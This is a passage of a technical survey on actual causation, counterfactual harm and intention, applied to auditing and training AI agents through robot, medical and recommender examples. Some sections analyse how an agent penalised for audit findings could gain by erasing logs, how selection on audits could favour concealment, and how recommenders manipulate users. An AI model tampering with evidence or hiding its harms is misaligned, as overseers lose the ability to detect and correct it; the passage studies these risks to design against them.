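Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a more discerning definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it again. The definition applies to a structural causal model together with a context $\vec u$, which fixes all the random inputs and therefore everything that happened. A candidate cause $\vec X = \vec x$ is one or more variables with their values. It is an actual cause of an outcome $\varphi$ if it meets three conditions:

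- **AC1.** Both $\vec X = \vec x$ and $\varphi$ actually happened.
- **AC2.** There is an alternative value $\vec x'$ and a set of other variables $\vec W$, with actual values $\vec w$, such that $\varphi$ would not have happened if $\vec X$ had been $\vec x'$ while $\vec W$ stayed at $\vec w$:

$$\varphi_{\vec x',\,\vec w}(\vec u) = \text{false}$$

- **AC3.** No smaller part of $\vec X$ meets the first two conditions.

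AC3 removes irrelevant details. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause. AC2 is the but-for test, except that we may hold some variables $\vec W$ at their actual values. If $\vec W$ is empty, AC2 is just the but-for test.

The earlier versions also allowed $\vec W$ to take values it never had, which produced strange results. Suppose one man loads a second man's gun, the second man does not fire, and a third man shoots a prisoner dead. Under the 2001 definition, loading the unused gun was a cause of death, because the prisoner's life would have depended on it if the second man had fired and the third had not. The modified definition excludes that scenario because it requires $\vec W$ to keep its actual values.

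When both robots shove at once, removing only one shove still leaves the person wet, whether or not we freeze the other at its actual value of 1, so neither shove is a cause by itself. Removing both keeps the person dry, so the two shoves together are the cause, and each is part of it. Halpern notes that what we call causes in ordinary language often correspond to parts of causes under this definition. An auditor who wants to hold both robots to account therefore has to look for parts of causes as well as whole ones.

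Whether a party caused the harm can depend on how much each party contributed. In one of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die.

| Amount needed to kill the fish | Verdict under the modified definition |
|---|---|
| 120 kg | Each company is a cause |
| 80 kg | Only company A is a cause |
| 50 kg | The two together are the cause, and each is part of it |

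In the middle row, company B isn't part of a cause, because A's 100 kilograms were enough and B's 60 were not. B would usually count as a contributor under the law, though. Halpern suggests using a separate measure of blame in such cases, which depends on how much pollutant B thought A was likely to dump.

Now suppose the first robot shoves the person into the river a second before the second robot charges through the spot where he was standing. The second robot would have knocked him in if he had still been there, so the first again passes the but-for test as innocent. Philosophers call this pre-emption. The equation $R = \max(A, B)$ can't distinguish it from the simultaneous shoves, so we need variables for which robot actually knocks him in. Halpern does the same for two children throwing rocks at a bottle. Here the equations become

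$$H_A = A, \qquad H_B = B\,(1 - H_A), \qquad R = \max(H_A, H_B)$$

In fact $H_A$ is 1 and $H_B$ is 0. If we freeze $H_B$ at 0 and remove the first robot's action, the person stays on the path, so the first robot caused his fall. The first robot has already knocked him in, so removing the second robot's charge makes no difference, whatever we freeze, and the second robot is neither a cause nor part of one.

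Because the result depends on which variables the model includes, an investigator can partly control it. In the example of the simultaneous shoves, we can add a variable that is 1 only if the second robot knocks the person in unaided. The first robot's shove then counts as the whole cause, because if we freeze the new variable at 0 and remove that shove, he stays dry. The second robot's shove is no longer part of the cause. Halpern considers this a feature, because including the variable shows that the modeller cares whether the first robot was involved. But the second robot's manufacturer would also have a reason to prefer this model, since it clears their robot.

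### From cause to harm

Causing an outcome is not the same as harming someone. A waiter who gets no tip is worse off than he would have been with one, and the customer caused this, but whether the customer harmed him seems to depend on whether he could expect a tip. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, handle this with a default utility $d$. They give each outcome $o$ a utility $u(o)$ between 0 and 1 for the person affected. An action harms her if

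- **H1.** the actual outcome is worse than the default, $u(o) < d$; and
- **H2.** taking this action rather than some alternative caused $o$ rather than a better outcome $o'$, so that $u(o) < u(o')$.

"Caused" here has Halpern's modified sense, so an investigator may hold variables fixed to reach $o'$. Strict harm adds a third condition, **H3**, which requires the actual outcome to be no better than the one the alternative would have produced with nothing held fixed. Withholding a tip is a harm in the United States, where waiters expect tips and the default therefore includes one, but H1 fails in countries where waiters don't expect them, because the default there has no tip.

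Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use a default action $\bar a$ instead of a default utility. They measure how much better off the person would have been if the agent had taken it. If the agent takes action $a$ in circumstances $x$ and the outcome is $y$, the harm is

$$h(a, x, y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a, x, y)\, \max\{0,\ U(\bar a, x, y^*) - U(a, x, y)\}$$

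The probability is how likely it is, given what happened, that the default would have led to outcome $y^*$. The maximum ensures that only losses count as harm. Reversing the subtraction gives the benefit, and expected benefit minus expected harm equals the gain in expected utility over the default.

Beckers and colleagues' example of an autonomous car shows how the two definitions differ. The car detects a stationary vehicle that it would hit in eight seconds. Bob, the car's driver, is allowed ten seconds to take control, so the system steers into the safety fence without alerting him, which injures him. His utility is 0.5 if the car hits the fence, 0 if it hits the vehicle, and 1 if he is unhurt.

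With a default utility of 1, H1 holds. H2 also holds, because if the system had done nothing and we hold fixed that the car did not hit the vehicle, Bob would have been unhurt. Steering into the fence therefore harmed him. But if the system had actually done nothing, the car would have hit the vehicle and his utility would have been 0, so H3 fails and the harm is not strict. The manufacturer can argue that the system harmed Bob but was justified. Bob can reply that the system could have alerted him instead, and that he could then have swerved and avoided both crashes. If the model includes this option and Bob is right that he could have avoided both crashes, he suffered strict harm.

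Under the definition of Richens and colleagues, the answer depends on what we compare with:

| Default action | Routes included | Bob's utility in the comparison | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | All | 0 | 0, and a benefit of 0.5 |
| Alert Bob, if he is right | All | 1 | 0.5 |
| Do nothing | All except the prevention of the other crash | 1 | 0.5 |

The last row uses their path-specific version of harm. It works like Pearl's path-specific effect, except that the blocked arrows carry their actual values. Here we block the arrow from hitting the fence to hitting the vehicle, so the comparison excludes the second crash.

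Richens and colleagues want this flexibility because one causal model can fit cases that we judge differently. In one example, a thief steals one of Bob's two dollars, which prevents another thief from taking both. In another, someone shoots a captive to spare him from being tortured to death. Both actions cause a loss and prevent a larger one. Richens and colleagues exclude the route through the second thief, so the theft counts as a harm. They include every route for the shooting because its purpose was to prevent the torture.

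Beckers and colleagues object that a modeller who can choose the routes can tailor the result, and they ask for a principled way to choose. This is a good objection because in these two stories the choice of routes follows the intuition it is supposed to explain. But their own definition also leaves important choices open. If a rescuer breaks a drowning woman's arm while pulling her out, whether the rescuer harmed her depends on whether the model includes a gentler rescue and on whether the default is an unbroken arm or survival.

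They also argue that a default action can never count as harmful under the rival definition, even when a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare, severe reaction. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a point of comparison. The treatment does no harm compared with itself, but an investigator can compare it with no treatment and find that it did a lot of harm.

Their main counterexample to Beckers and colleagues concerns an officer who decides not to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy marksman would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried, and another shoots him because the officer did not. If we freeze the first marksman's inaction and imagine the rescue, the soldier survives, so under Beckers and colleagues' definition the officer harmed him. H3 doesn't prevent this verdict, because the soldier would really have fared just as badly if the officer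 had tried to rescue him. The same freezing step correctly identified the first robot in the pre-emption case, but here it relies on a rescue that could not have succeeded.

A medical example shows how this disagreement affects statistics. Half of patients with a disease survive without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills the rest through an allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues assume that natural survival, resistance to treatment 1 and allergy to treatment 2 are independent. The last row below is based on Beckers and colleagues' definition under the same assumption, with survival as the default utility and all three options in the model.

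| | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Die, but would have lived untreated | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Die, but would have lived under some other option | 46% | 16% | 16% |

A regulator deciding whether to approve the drugs would probably want the second row, which shows that only treatment 2 kills people who would have recovered without it. The family of a patient who died on treatment 1 might want the third row, because treatment 2 could have saved him. If the hospital doesn't stock treatment 2 and the model doesn't include it, treatment 1 harms nobody by either measure.

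### The check as a procedure

To apply Beckers and colleagues' definition, an investigator needs a log of what happened, a causal model that includes the logged variables, the actions the agent could have taken, and the utilities and default. The log rarely determines every random input, so the investigator may have to estimate some of them. For a single action, the check then runs as follows:

1. Confirm that the action and the outcome both occurred, and that the outcome was worse than the default.
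2. Choose an alternative action and a set of other variables to freeze at their logged values.
3. Recompute everything downstream and see whether the outcome improves.
4. If it does, record a harm, together with the alternative and the frozen variables that demonstrate it. If not, try another combination.
5. For strict harm, also recompute the outcome with nothing frozen and check that the alternative would not have been worse.

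If no single action passes, the investigator can test pairs and larger groups of actions, keeping only groups that contain no smaller cause.

The number of sets to search grows exponentially with the number of variables that might be frozen. With 20 variables, there are about a million sets to try for each alternative action, and with 50 there are about $10^{15}$. Halpern proves that the problem is NP-complete when the cause is a single variable, so no known algorithm avoids an exponential search in the worst case, although checking a proposed set is quick. For causes that may contain several variables, the problem is $D^P$-complete, because AC3 also requires checking that no smaller group would do. The problem is harder still under the original and updated definitions, where it is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete and $D_2^P$-complete respectively.

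A finding of harm therefore comes with a short proof, while clearing an agent may require trying every combination. An investigator who runs out of time without finding a cause should report the search as inconclusive, because clearing the agent would favour agents with complicated behaviour.

Deciding whether an action caused harm is at least as hard as deciding whether it was a cause. Beckers and colleagues expect this to matter little because they think models used to judge harm will have few variables with few values. Richens and colleagues doubt this, and point out that even their simple model of drug doses has continuous actions and outcomes, which can't be enumerated. Their measure compares the actual outcome with a single default, so it avoids a search through alternatives, but it requires a good estimate of what the default would have done to the same person.

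### Audit, penalty and veto

An audit of whether the agent caused the harm can help to assign liability or identify which action engineers should fix, but it comes too late to prevent that harm. To influence what an agent does, designers have to include harm in its training or predict harm before it acts.

For a penalty, Richens and colleagues subtract harm from the user's utility:

$$V = U - \lambda h$$

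With $\lambda = 1$ and a utility of 1 for survival, treatment 1 has an expected score of 0.8 and treatment 2 has 0.7, although both save the same number of patients. A veto would use the same prediction, for example to block any action whose expected harm exceeds a limit. Both methods forecast harm instead of checking for it after the event, so the agent can still cause harms that the model doesn't predict.

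Penalising harm differs from penalising risk. In another of their examples, an assistant manages Alice's investment, which has an expected return of \$100 and a standard deviation of \$100. The assistant can scale the investment by any factor up to 20, make a clever trade that adds \$10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return \$80. An assistant that maximises expected return scales the investment by 20, so a loss of \$100 becomes a loss of \$2,000. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the clever trade, and if the penalty is large enough, it cancels the investment. This assistant treats market losses as though it had caused them. An assistant that penalises harm strongly enough makes the clever trade, which leaves Alice better off whatever the market does.

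They also tested the penalty on a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, which they built from randomised trial data. With $\lambda = 100$, the best dose fell from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day. Choosing a lower dose could cut expected harm by 90 percent and the treatment effect by only 2 percent. These figures depend on the model's assumption about how the same patient would have responded to a different dose, which the trials could not measure.

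Richens and colleagues prove that training an agent on feedback that already marks harmful actions down cannot work in every environment. Suppose half of all patients survive with a drug and half survive without it. In one population, the same people survive either way, so the drug harms nobody. In another, the drug cures everyone who would have died and kills everyone who would have lived, so it harms half the population. Any objective that depends only on actions, circumstances and outcomes gives the drug the same score in both populations. The proof uses such differences to show that, for any objective of this kind, the environment can change in a way that may lead an agent optimising it to choose a needlessly harmful action, even if the agent retrains after the change. The theorem requires the user's utility to depend on outcomes in a basic way for the default and at least two other actions.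 It does not show how often such changes occur in practice.

For agents that act repeatedly, Richens and colleagues propose, but do not test, a version of Q-learning's update that subtracts $\lambda h$ from the reward at every step. Their formula compares each step's reward with the reward the default action would have given at that step. An action that lowers next month's reward therefore incurs no penalty today. Next month the comparison starts from the world the agent has left, so the harm may never be counted. A designer worried about slow changes in a user's opinions would need to compare whole sequences of events.

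### Several agents and many steps

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, extend the check to groups of agents that act repeatedly, each seeing only part of the world. They represent the recorded run as a structural causal model, so an investigator can change one agent's action at one step and recompute everything after it. The probabilities alone don't determine what would have happened, so they assume a particular class of models.

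The freezing step can give the wrong answer when agents respond to one another. In an example that Halpern also discusses, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee. An assassin adds poison only because he sees this, and the victim survives. If we freeze the poison and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the bodyguard's action counts as a cause of survival. But without the antidote there would have been no poison. To fix this, Halpern excludes scenarios that are less normal than what actually happened, such as the assassin poisoning coffee that contains no antidote.

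Triantafyllou and colleagues give cases where this remedy is not enough, because the definition does not fully account for the conditions under which agents choose their actions. Their own definition adds variables for the information each agent bases its decisions on. It also satisfies two properties, which they call counterfactual eligibility and actual cause-witness minimality, that the older definitions can violate.

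They measured how often this happens in simulated games of Goofspiel, a card game used as a benchmark for multi-agent learning. In one configuration, where the agents took 12 actions in total, most games had at least two actions that violated counterfactual eligibility under Halpern's modified definition and at least three that did under the but-for test. Most games also had 13 or more actual causes under the modified definition, and at least four of these violated the other property. Correcting the violations changed the agents' degrees of responsibility, and the maximum total change ranged from 50 to 112 percent depending on how responsibility was calculated. These results are evidence that the choice of definition matters, but they are weaker evidence that the new definition is right, because the same paper introduced the properties.

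A degree of responsibility divides an outcome among the agents that helped to cause it. Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed in 2004 setting it to $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome would depend on the agent's action. Each of the two robots that shove at once gets 1/2, because we have to remove the other robot's shove before the outcome depends on its own. If ten robots shove, each gets 1/10.

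Counting changes in this way could lower an agent's responsibility when it takes extra harmful actions. Suppose a robot shoves the person three times, and any one shove would have been enough to cause the harm. If its own extra shoves count as changes, its responsibility falls from 1 to 1/3. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose methods that prevent an agent from reducing its responsibility by adding actions that would have to change. This protection would matter particularly if designers used responsibility as a training penalty, because an agent could otherwise learn to exploit the formula. The methods also account for how many actual causes each agent took part in.

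Long runs also make the search for causes much larger. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses Monte Carlo tree search to find actual causes under the definition of Triantafyllou and colleagues. This method concentrates on the more promising branches. Each agent's responsibility is then calculated from the causes found, so it may be wrong if the search stops early and misses some.

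*Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) studies how much of an action's effect on an outcome travels through the behaviour of a chosen set of other agents. For example, if a recommender promotes angry posts and professional writers respond with angrier ones, an investigator might want to separate the effect that passes through the writers. The paper gives conditions under which data can identify this quantity and an algorithm for estimating it. It reports that the method worked in an experiment where its theoretical assumptions did not hold. It leaves for future work a formula for dividing an action's effect among the agents and later states of the environment that carried it.

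## The two approaches compared on the same cases

A path-specific objective changes an agent's reasons for acting, while a check for actual causation determines what its action caused. Intention connects the two, because an agent that intends an outcome acts in order to cause it. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intention by whether the agent would still have a reason for its action if the outcome were guaranteed anyway.

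### Formal definitions of intention

Let $U_a$ be the agent's utility if it takes action $a$, and let $O_a$ be the values that a set of variables $O$ would take under $a$. The agent intends to affect $O$ by doing $a$ if $O$ is part of some set $O'$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}[U_a] \le \max_{a' \in \mathrm{REF}(a)} \mathbb{E}[U_{a',\,O'_a}]$$

and no smaller part of $O'$ satisfies this condition. The expectations use the agent's own beliefs. $\mathrm{REF}(a)$ is the reference set, the alternatives with which we compare $a$. If the variables in $O'$ would take their values under $a$ anyway, at least one alternative becomes as good as $a$.

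In the barging example, an ordinary agent pushes the person into the river so that it can take the short path and earn 10. If it tried to take the short path without pushing, it would earn 0 because he would be in the way. This alternative would also earn 10 if he were in the river anyway, so the agent intends to affect his position.

The result changes if the long path is the only alternative in the reference set. The long path earns 1 even if the person is in the river, so guaranteeing that he is there does not make it as good as pushing him. Guaranteeing that the ice cream arrives unmelted is enough to make the two equally good. The smallest set therefore contains the ice cream but not the person's position, and by this definition the agent did not intend to move him.

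Carey calls the definition above additive intent, because it gives the alternative plan an effect that only the chosen plan would have had. He adds a subtractive version, which takes the effect away from the chosen plan. If $\pi^*$ is the chosen policy and $\pi'$ is a worse alternative, there is subtractive intent to influence the variables in a smallest set $Z$ satisfying

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{Z_{\pi'}}] \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[U]$$

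If the agent took the long path, the person would stay where he was. If he stayed there despite the push, the agent's plan to push him and take the short path would earn 0, less than the 1 from the long path. The subtractive version therefore counts the push as intended whichever alternative we use.

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) revise a different part of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's original account. Under that account, an agent intends a particular outcome only if it intends to affect the variable and the outcome is the best one it considers possible. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender that can show addictive videos to keep a user watching. The user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which gives the recommender its highest reward, but the recommender cannot make this happen. The original account implies that the recommender intends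 her to "watch" only when she is asleep.

Their own definition considers the agent's effects in each setting of the random inputs. An agent that follows $\pi$ intentionally causes an outcome if the variable belongs to a set $Y$, and the setting to a collection $W$, such that for some alternative $\hat\pi$

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[U_{Y_{\pi|W}}\big]$$

The subscript means the variables in $Y$ take their values under $\pi$, but only in the settings in $W$. Both $Y$ and $W$ must be as small as possible. When the user is asleep, the app runs no matter what the recommender does, so $W$ excludes those settings. The recommender therefore intends her to watch only in settings where its choice of video keeps her watching.

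### Why intention and incentive have the same graph

All these versions of intention have the same graphical criterion as an instrumental control incentive, which is a directed path from the decision through the variable to a utility. If no such path runs through the person's position, either the agent cannot affect that position or the position does not affect the agent's utility. Guaranteeing the position therefore changes nothing, and a smallest set would leave it out.

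If there is a path, the proof of the incentive criterion uses a model in which every variable on the path copies the agent's choice of 0 or 1. The agent in this model also has intent. If a variable on the path would be 1 anyway, choosing 0 also earns 1, so the agent has additive intent. If that variable stays at 0 when the agent chooses 1, the agent earns 0, so it also has subtractive intent.

The concepts can still differ in a particular model. An incentive concerns optimal policies, whereas intention concerns the policy the agent chose, judged by its own beliefs. Subtractive intent also requires a larger loss than an incentive, for which any change is enough. In the earlier recommender example, suggesting a discussion group gave a click probability of 0.8, and restoring the user's calm opinions lowered this to 0.4. That is still above the default article's 0.3, so the recommender intends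 to change her opinions only as one of two reasons for suggesting the group, along with making her visit more often.

### What an intended outcome implies about causation

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own causal model. The proof covers single-decision models in which each variable has its own independent random input. It holds no variables fixed, so it shows that the decision passes the simple but-for test against one alternative. If the outcome had been the same under that alternative, the setting would not have belonged to the smallest collection $W$.

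The theorem holds in only one direction, although Carey's thesis describes it as an equivalence. An agent can cause an outcome without intending it. Ward and colleagues give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He causes the loss of the car but does not intend it, because he would have lit the fire even if the car had been safe. The theorem therefore does not rule out that an agent with a path-specific objective will damage a delicate state, even though the agent cannot intend to influence that state.

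The theorem is also about the agent's model, which may be wrong. Suppose a robot with a lagging camera pushes at a person who has already jumped into the river. The push caused the fall in the robot's model but not in the real world. An investigator therefore cannot rule out intent by showing that the robot did not cause the fall.

Investigators can sometimes test intention without knowing an agent's beliefs. Ward and colleagues propose guaranteeing an outcome and watching whether the agent changes its behaviour. They prove that this test agrees with their definition of intention if the agent adapts optimally to every such change and departs from an alternative only when it does strictly better. They apply the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which one agent had trained with the coin always at the far right. When researchers put a coin in front of this agent, it still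 ran to the end of the level, so collecting the coin was not enough to explain its behaviour.

They also tried the method on GPT-4. When they told it to make a user say "banana", it stopped trying once the user had said the word. GPT-4 also translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. By the test, GPT-4 had intended to teach him. This result is harder to interpret because the added sentence also named the explosive, which may have told GPT-4 what it was translating or made it more cautious. These few hand-picked prompts to a model from 2023 illustrate the method but don't show that it is reliable.

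### Five versions of the barging case

The five cases below use the same payoffs. The path-specific agent treats people's positions as delicate and freezes them at their current values. The check applies Halpern's definition of actual cause to the fall into the river.

| Case | Path-specific agent | Result of the check | Which result seems right |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent pushes to clear the short path | Takes the long path | If an ordinary agent pushes, it caused the fall | Both, but only the objective prevents the fall |
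| The agent slips, then profits | Takes the short path after the slip | The slip caused the fall | The check |
| Another robot pushes at the same moment | Takes the long path without pushing | An agent that also pushes is part of the cause | Both |
| The fall is a by-product that earns nothing | Knocks the person in | The agent caused the fall | The check |
| An agent persuades someone else to push | Takes the long path without persuading anyone | Persuading him would be a cause, and so would his push | Both, but the objective needs less evidence |

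**Pushing to gain the short path.** In this original case, the path-specific agent takes the long path. The check correctly identifies an ordinary agent's push as the cause of the fall, but only after the person has got wet. Designers could penalise the agent whenever the check shows that it caused harm, but they would still have to decide how bad the fall was, a judgement that a path-specific objective avoids.

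**Slipping and then profiting.** Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count an action as intended only if the agent expected it to be at least as good as every alternative. A path-specific agent that pushes by mistake does not intend to push, because it scored the long path higher. It then takes the short path and earns 10. The check seems more useful here because somebody should fix the fault that made the robot slip, and the victim may deserve compensation whatever the robot intended.

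The check can also apply to what the robot does next. If the robot could have pulled the person out, and the causal model includes that option, then leaving for the ice cream caused him to stay in the water. Records of such accidents are evidence about training. The agent that acts at random a tenth of the time should push the person in about one decision in thirty. If it pushes in one decision in five, its designers should suspect that it has learned to pursue something other than the path-specific objective.

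**Pushing together.** Suppose another robot will push the person whatever our agent does. If the designers freeze his position, the agent expects him to stay on the path and takes the long way. If they instead simulate what would happen without the agent's push, they predict that he will be in the river. Waiting for the path to clear and joining in the push then both score 10, so the agent is indifferent, but even a tiny penalty for pushing would make it wait.

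If an ordinary agent does push, it is part of the cause under Halpern's definition, although not under the but-for test. Ward and colleagues' definition of intention gives a stranger result. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the other robot will push, and pushes to make sure the person falls. Under this definition, it intentionally causes the fall in settings where the other robot does nothing. When both push, the person would have fallen anyway, so that setting is left out of the smallest collection and the fall is not intentional. Yet the agent could not tell the two settings apart and pushed for the same reason in both. The path-specific objective removes that reason whether or not the other robot pushes.

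Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define a degree of blameworthiness, which measures how much the agent believed its action raised the probability of the outcome, compared with an alternative action. Ignoring the costs of the actions, the ordinary agent's degree is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If two robots each justifiably believe that the other will push with probability 0.9, each robot's degree is 0.1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find a similar result disconcerting in an example about overfishing, and suggest also assessing the group as a single agent.

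**Causing a fall that earns nothing.** Suppose a second person is sitting beside the long path, where he blocks nobody. The agent earns 1 if it brushes past him, which knocks him into the river, and 0.9 if it goes around him, because the ice cream melts a little more. His position does not affect the reward, so freezing it makes no difference, and the path-specific agent brushes past. The agent has no incentive or intention to knock him in. The check correctly identifies the agent as the cause of the fall, and a penalty of just over 0.1 would have prevented it.

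**Persuading someone else.** Suppose an agent can persuade a passer-by to push the person off the short path. The passer-by is part of the robust state, and the objective also ignores the robust state's influence on the delicate state, so persuading him scores no better than pushing the person directly. This holds even if the designers never thought of him, because the score uses the person's frozen position no matter what moved the real person. But the agent could still gain by lying to the passer-by to get him to fetch the ice cream, because the designers have not marked his beliefs as delicate.

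To show that the persuasion caused the fall, an investigator has to establish that the passer-by would not have pushed without it. This is harder if someone else was ready to persuade the passer-by. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a case by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in which Jones poisons Smith, but Black would have persuaded Jones to shoot Smith if Jones hadn't poisoned him. If we hold fixed that Black did nothing, Smith would have lived without the poison, so Jones caused his death. By the same reasoning, our agent is still a cause of the fall if a second robot would otherwise have persuaded the passer-by.

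### Timing, knowledge, defaults and cost

When the damage is irreversible, as when the person pushed into the river can't swim, the check can only help prevent future cases, even if it correctly finds who pushed him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe causation as a retrospective judgement and blameworthiness as a prospective one, and expect autonomous agents to rely mainly on prospective judgements. They cite the psychologist Fiery Cushman, who found that people judge how wrong an act was largely by the agent's state of mind, but also consider what the act caused when they decide on punishment. This suggests using a path-specific objective to influence the agent's choices and the check to decide who should pay for the damage.

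The approaches also require different causal knowledge. Designers can rule out an incentive using only the arrows in a diagram, but to compute a path-specific score they need to predict what the delicate state would be under the default in every situation where the agent will act. An investigator needs to explain only one run, and she can use records of what happened and add variables that nobody considered beforehand. But she needs equations for that case, including how this passer-by would have behaved if the agent had left him alone. That may be harder to establish than the average behaviour of passers-by.

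Both approaches require choosing a default, and intention depends on the reference set in a similar way. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man chooses between two jobs that each pay \$1,000. One will impress his girlfriend and the other will please his parents. If he takes the first job and we compare it with having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If everyone expected him to take the other job, we compare it with that job, which pays the same, so he intends only to impress her.

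The path-specific score added little to the training time in Farquhar and colleagues' simulation, but the simulator made the hypothetical preferences easy to compute. The larger drawback may be lost reward, such as the 9 that the barging agent gives up by taking the long path. The check requires no computation until something goes wrong, but it can then require a long search. Deciding whether an action is part of a cause, as in the case of two robots pushing together, is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete, which researchers believe is harder than NP-complete. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that deciding whether an agent intended an outcome is equally hard, but note that it takes polynomial time if only a limited number of outcomes matter to the agent.

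### The incentive created by penalising a verdict

*Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation* (Herlau, 2022) applies the check during training. Its method learns a policy under the constraint that the agent should not be the actual cause of harm, and assigns blame when the agent's actions cause an undesirable outcome. In a toy ethical dilemma, a natural choice of reward led to clearly undesirable behaviour, while an agent trained under the constraint avoided causing the harm. This shows that an agent can learn from judgments about causation, but one toy problem is little evidence about what happens when an agent can also interfere with those judgments.

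Interference is a concern in theory because a penalty for being found responsible, like an impact measure, makes the agent's utility depend on a new variable, the verdict. The diagram then allows an incentive to control the verdict and anything that affects it. Carey makes this argument about impact measures but does not discuss verdicts, so applying it to them is an inference from his result.

Suppose a finding of harm costs the agent 11. If it pushes the person and takes the short path, it ends up with 10 − 11 = −1, so the honest choice is the long path for 1. Now suppose it can erase the log after pushing, at a cost of 1. If this always works, the agent ends up with 9 and the penalty has taught it to destroy evidence. If it works with probability $p$, the plan beats the long path when

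$$9 - 11(1-p) > 1$$

which means that $p$ must be above 3/11, or about 27 percent. With a penalty of 100, erasing the log would have to work more than 92 percent of the time. But the larger penalty also makes erasing the log about nine times as valuable to an agent that has already pushed someone by accident.

The objection does not rule out every penalty of this kind, since an agent that cannot reach the log gains nothing from trying. Designers also want the agent to influence the verdict in one way, by not causing harm. But after the attack on Hugging Face, it would be unwise to assume that a capable agent will not interfere with the process.

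A path-specific objective could remove the gain from tampering while keeping the penalty. The designers would mark the log and the investigators as delicate, and score each action using the verdict that an untouched log would produce. They would keep the route from the push through the fall to the verdict, since the penalty depends on it. Pushing and erasing the log would then score 10 − 1 − 11 = −2. This fix uses the same logic as the designs against reward tampering and, like them, requires the designers to protect every part of the process that the agent could influence.

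### Checking simulated futures

Designers could also use the check, which judges past actions, to constrain what the agent does next. Before the agent acts, they would simulate many possible futures for each action it is considering, apply the check to each future, and forbid the action if it caused harm in too many of them.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines a quantity that such a constraint could use. Let $Y$ be 1 if the outcome is harmful and 0 otherwise, let $d_0$ be a baseline decision, and let $c$ be the circumstances. The expected causal harm of another decision $d_1$ is

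$$\Omega(d_1, d_0, c) = \mathbb{E}\big[Y_{d_1} \mid Y=0,\ D=d_0,\ c\big]$$

The expected causal harm of $d_1$ is the chance that it would cause harm and the baseline would not. Suppose the bank is icy, so the person sitting beside the long path falls in 10 percent of the time even if the robot goes around him. In 20 percent of cases, brushing past would knock him in when he would otherwise have stayed dry, so its expected causal harm is 0.2. A rule that limited his total chance of falling in to 5 percent would forbid both routes, but the same limit on expected causal harm would still allow the robot to go around him.

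*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* presents this as a causal account of harm rather than a counterfactual one. But the formula compares two decisions and holds nothing else fixed, so it would miss the harm when two robots push together. The formula also uses the agent's internal model, so an agent that wrongly believes people can step out of its way would calculate no harm from brushing past them.

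With a good simulator, the full check would rule out brushing past the person, pushing him or persuading someone else to push. It could not stop a slip, but it could keep the robot far enough away that a slip would be harmless. But if the simulator leaves out a route to harm, it will not predict that harm. Checking in advance therefore gives up the investigator's ability to add a missing variable once she knows what went wrong. The check must also be based directly on the simulated events, because a check that relied on the simulated log would approve any plan that included erasing it.

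The check could require a lot of computation. With ten possible actions, 1,000 simulated futures for each, and the option to hold fixed any subset of 20 variables, there could be about ten billion combinations to test before the agent takes a step. A small causal model would reduce this number but would miss more routes. An agent that searches for high-scoring actions may also find actions whose harm the simulator underestimates, even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

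The most promising design may combine these methods. A path-specific objective would remove the gain from pushing people or persuading others to push them. A check on simulated futures would forbid actions with harmful by-products, such as brushing past the person by the river. Investigators would still examine real accidents and give their findings to the designers to correct the diagram and the simulator. The findings would not enter the agent's reward.

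Even this separation may not last. If designers repeatedly keep only the agents with the cleanest records, they select for agents whose accidents investigators fail to detect. Selection on audit results might therefore favour concealment, much as selection favoured changing users in Krueger and colleagues' simulation. Nobody has tested this combined design.

### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

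Farquhar and colleagues want agents not to use delicate states "as a means to an end". Moral philosophers draw a similar distinction in the doctrine of double effect. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner summarise it as permitting an action if the agent intends its good effects, does not intend its bad effects as an end or a means, and the good outweighs the bad. A path-specific objective enforces only the part about means. The agent that knocks a person into the river for an extra 0.1 does not use him as a means, but few people would think slightly colder ice cream outweighs his fall.

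The trolley problem separates the two approaches more clearly. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one man. In a variant called the loop, the side track rejoins the main one, so the trolley would still reach the five if hitting the man did not stop it. People typically judge pulling the lever less permissible in the loop. Under the check, pulling the lever counts as the cause of the man's death in both cases.

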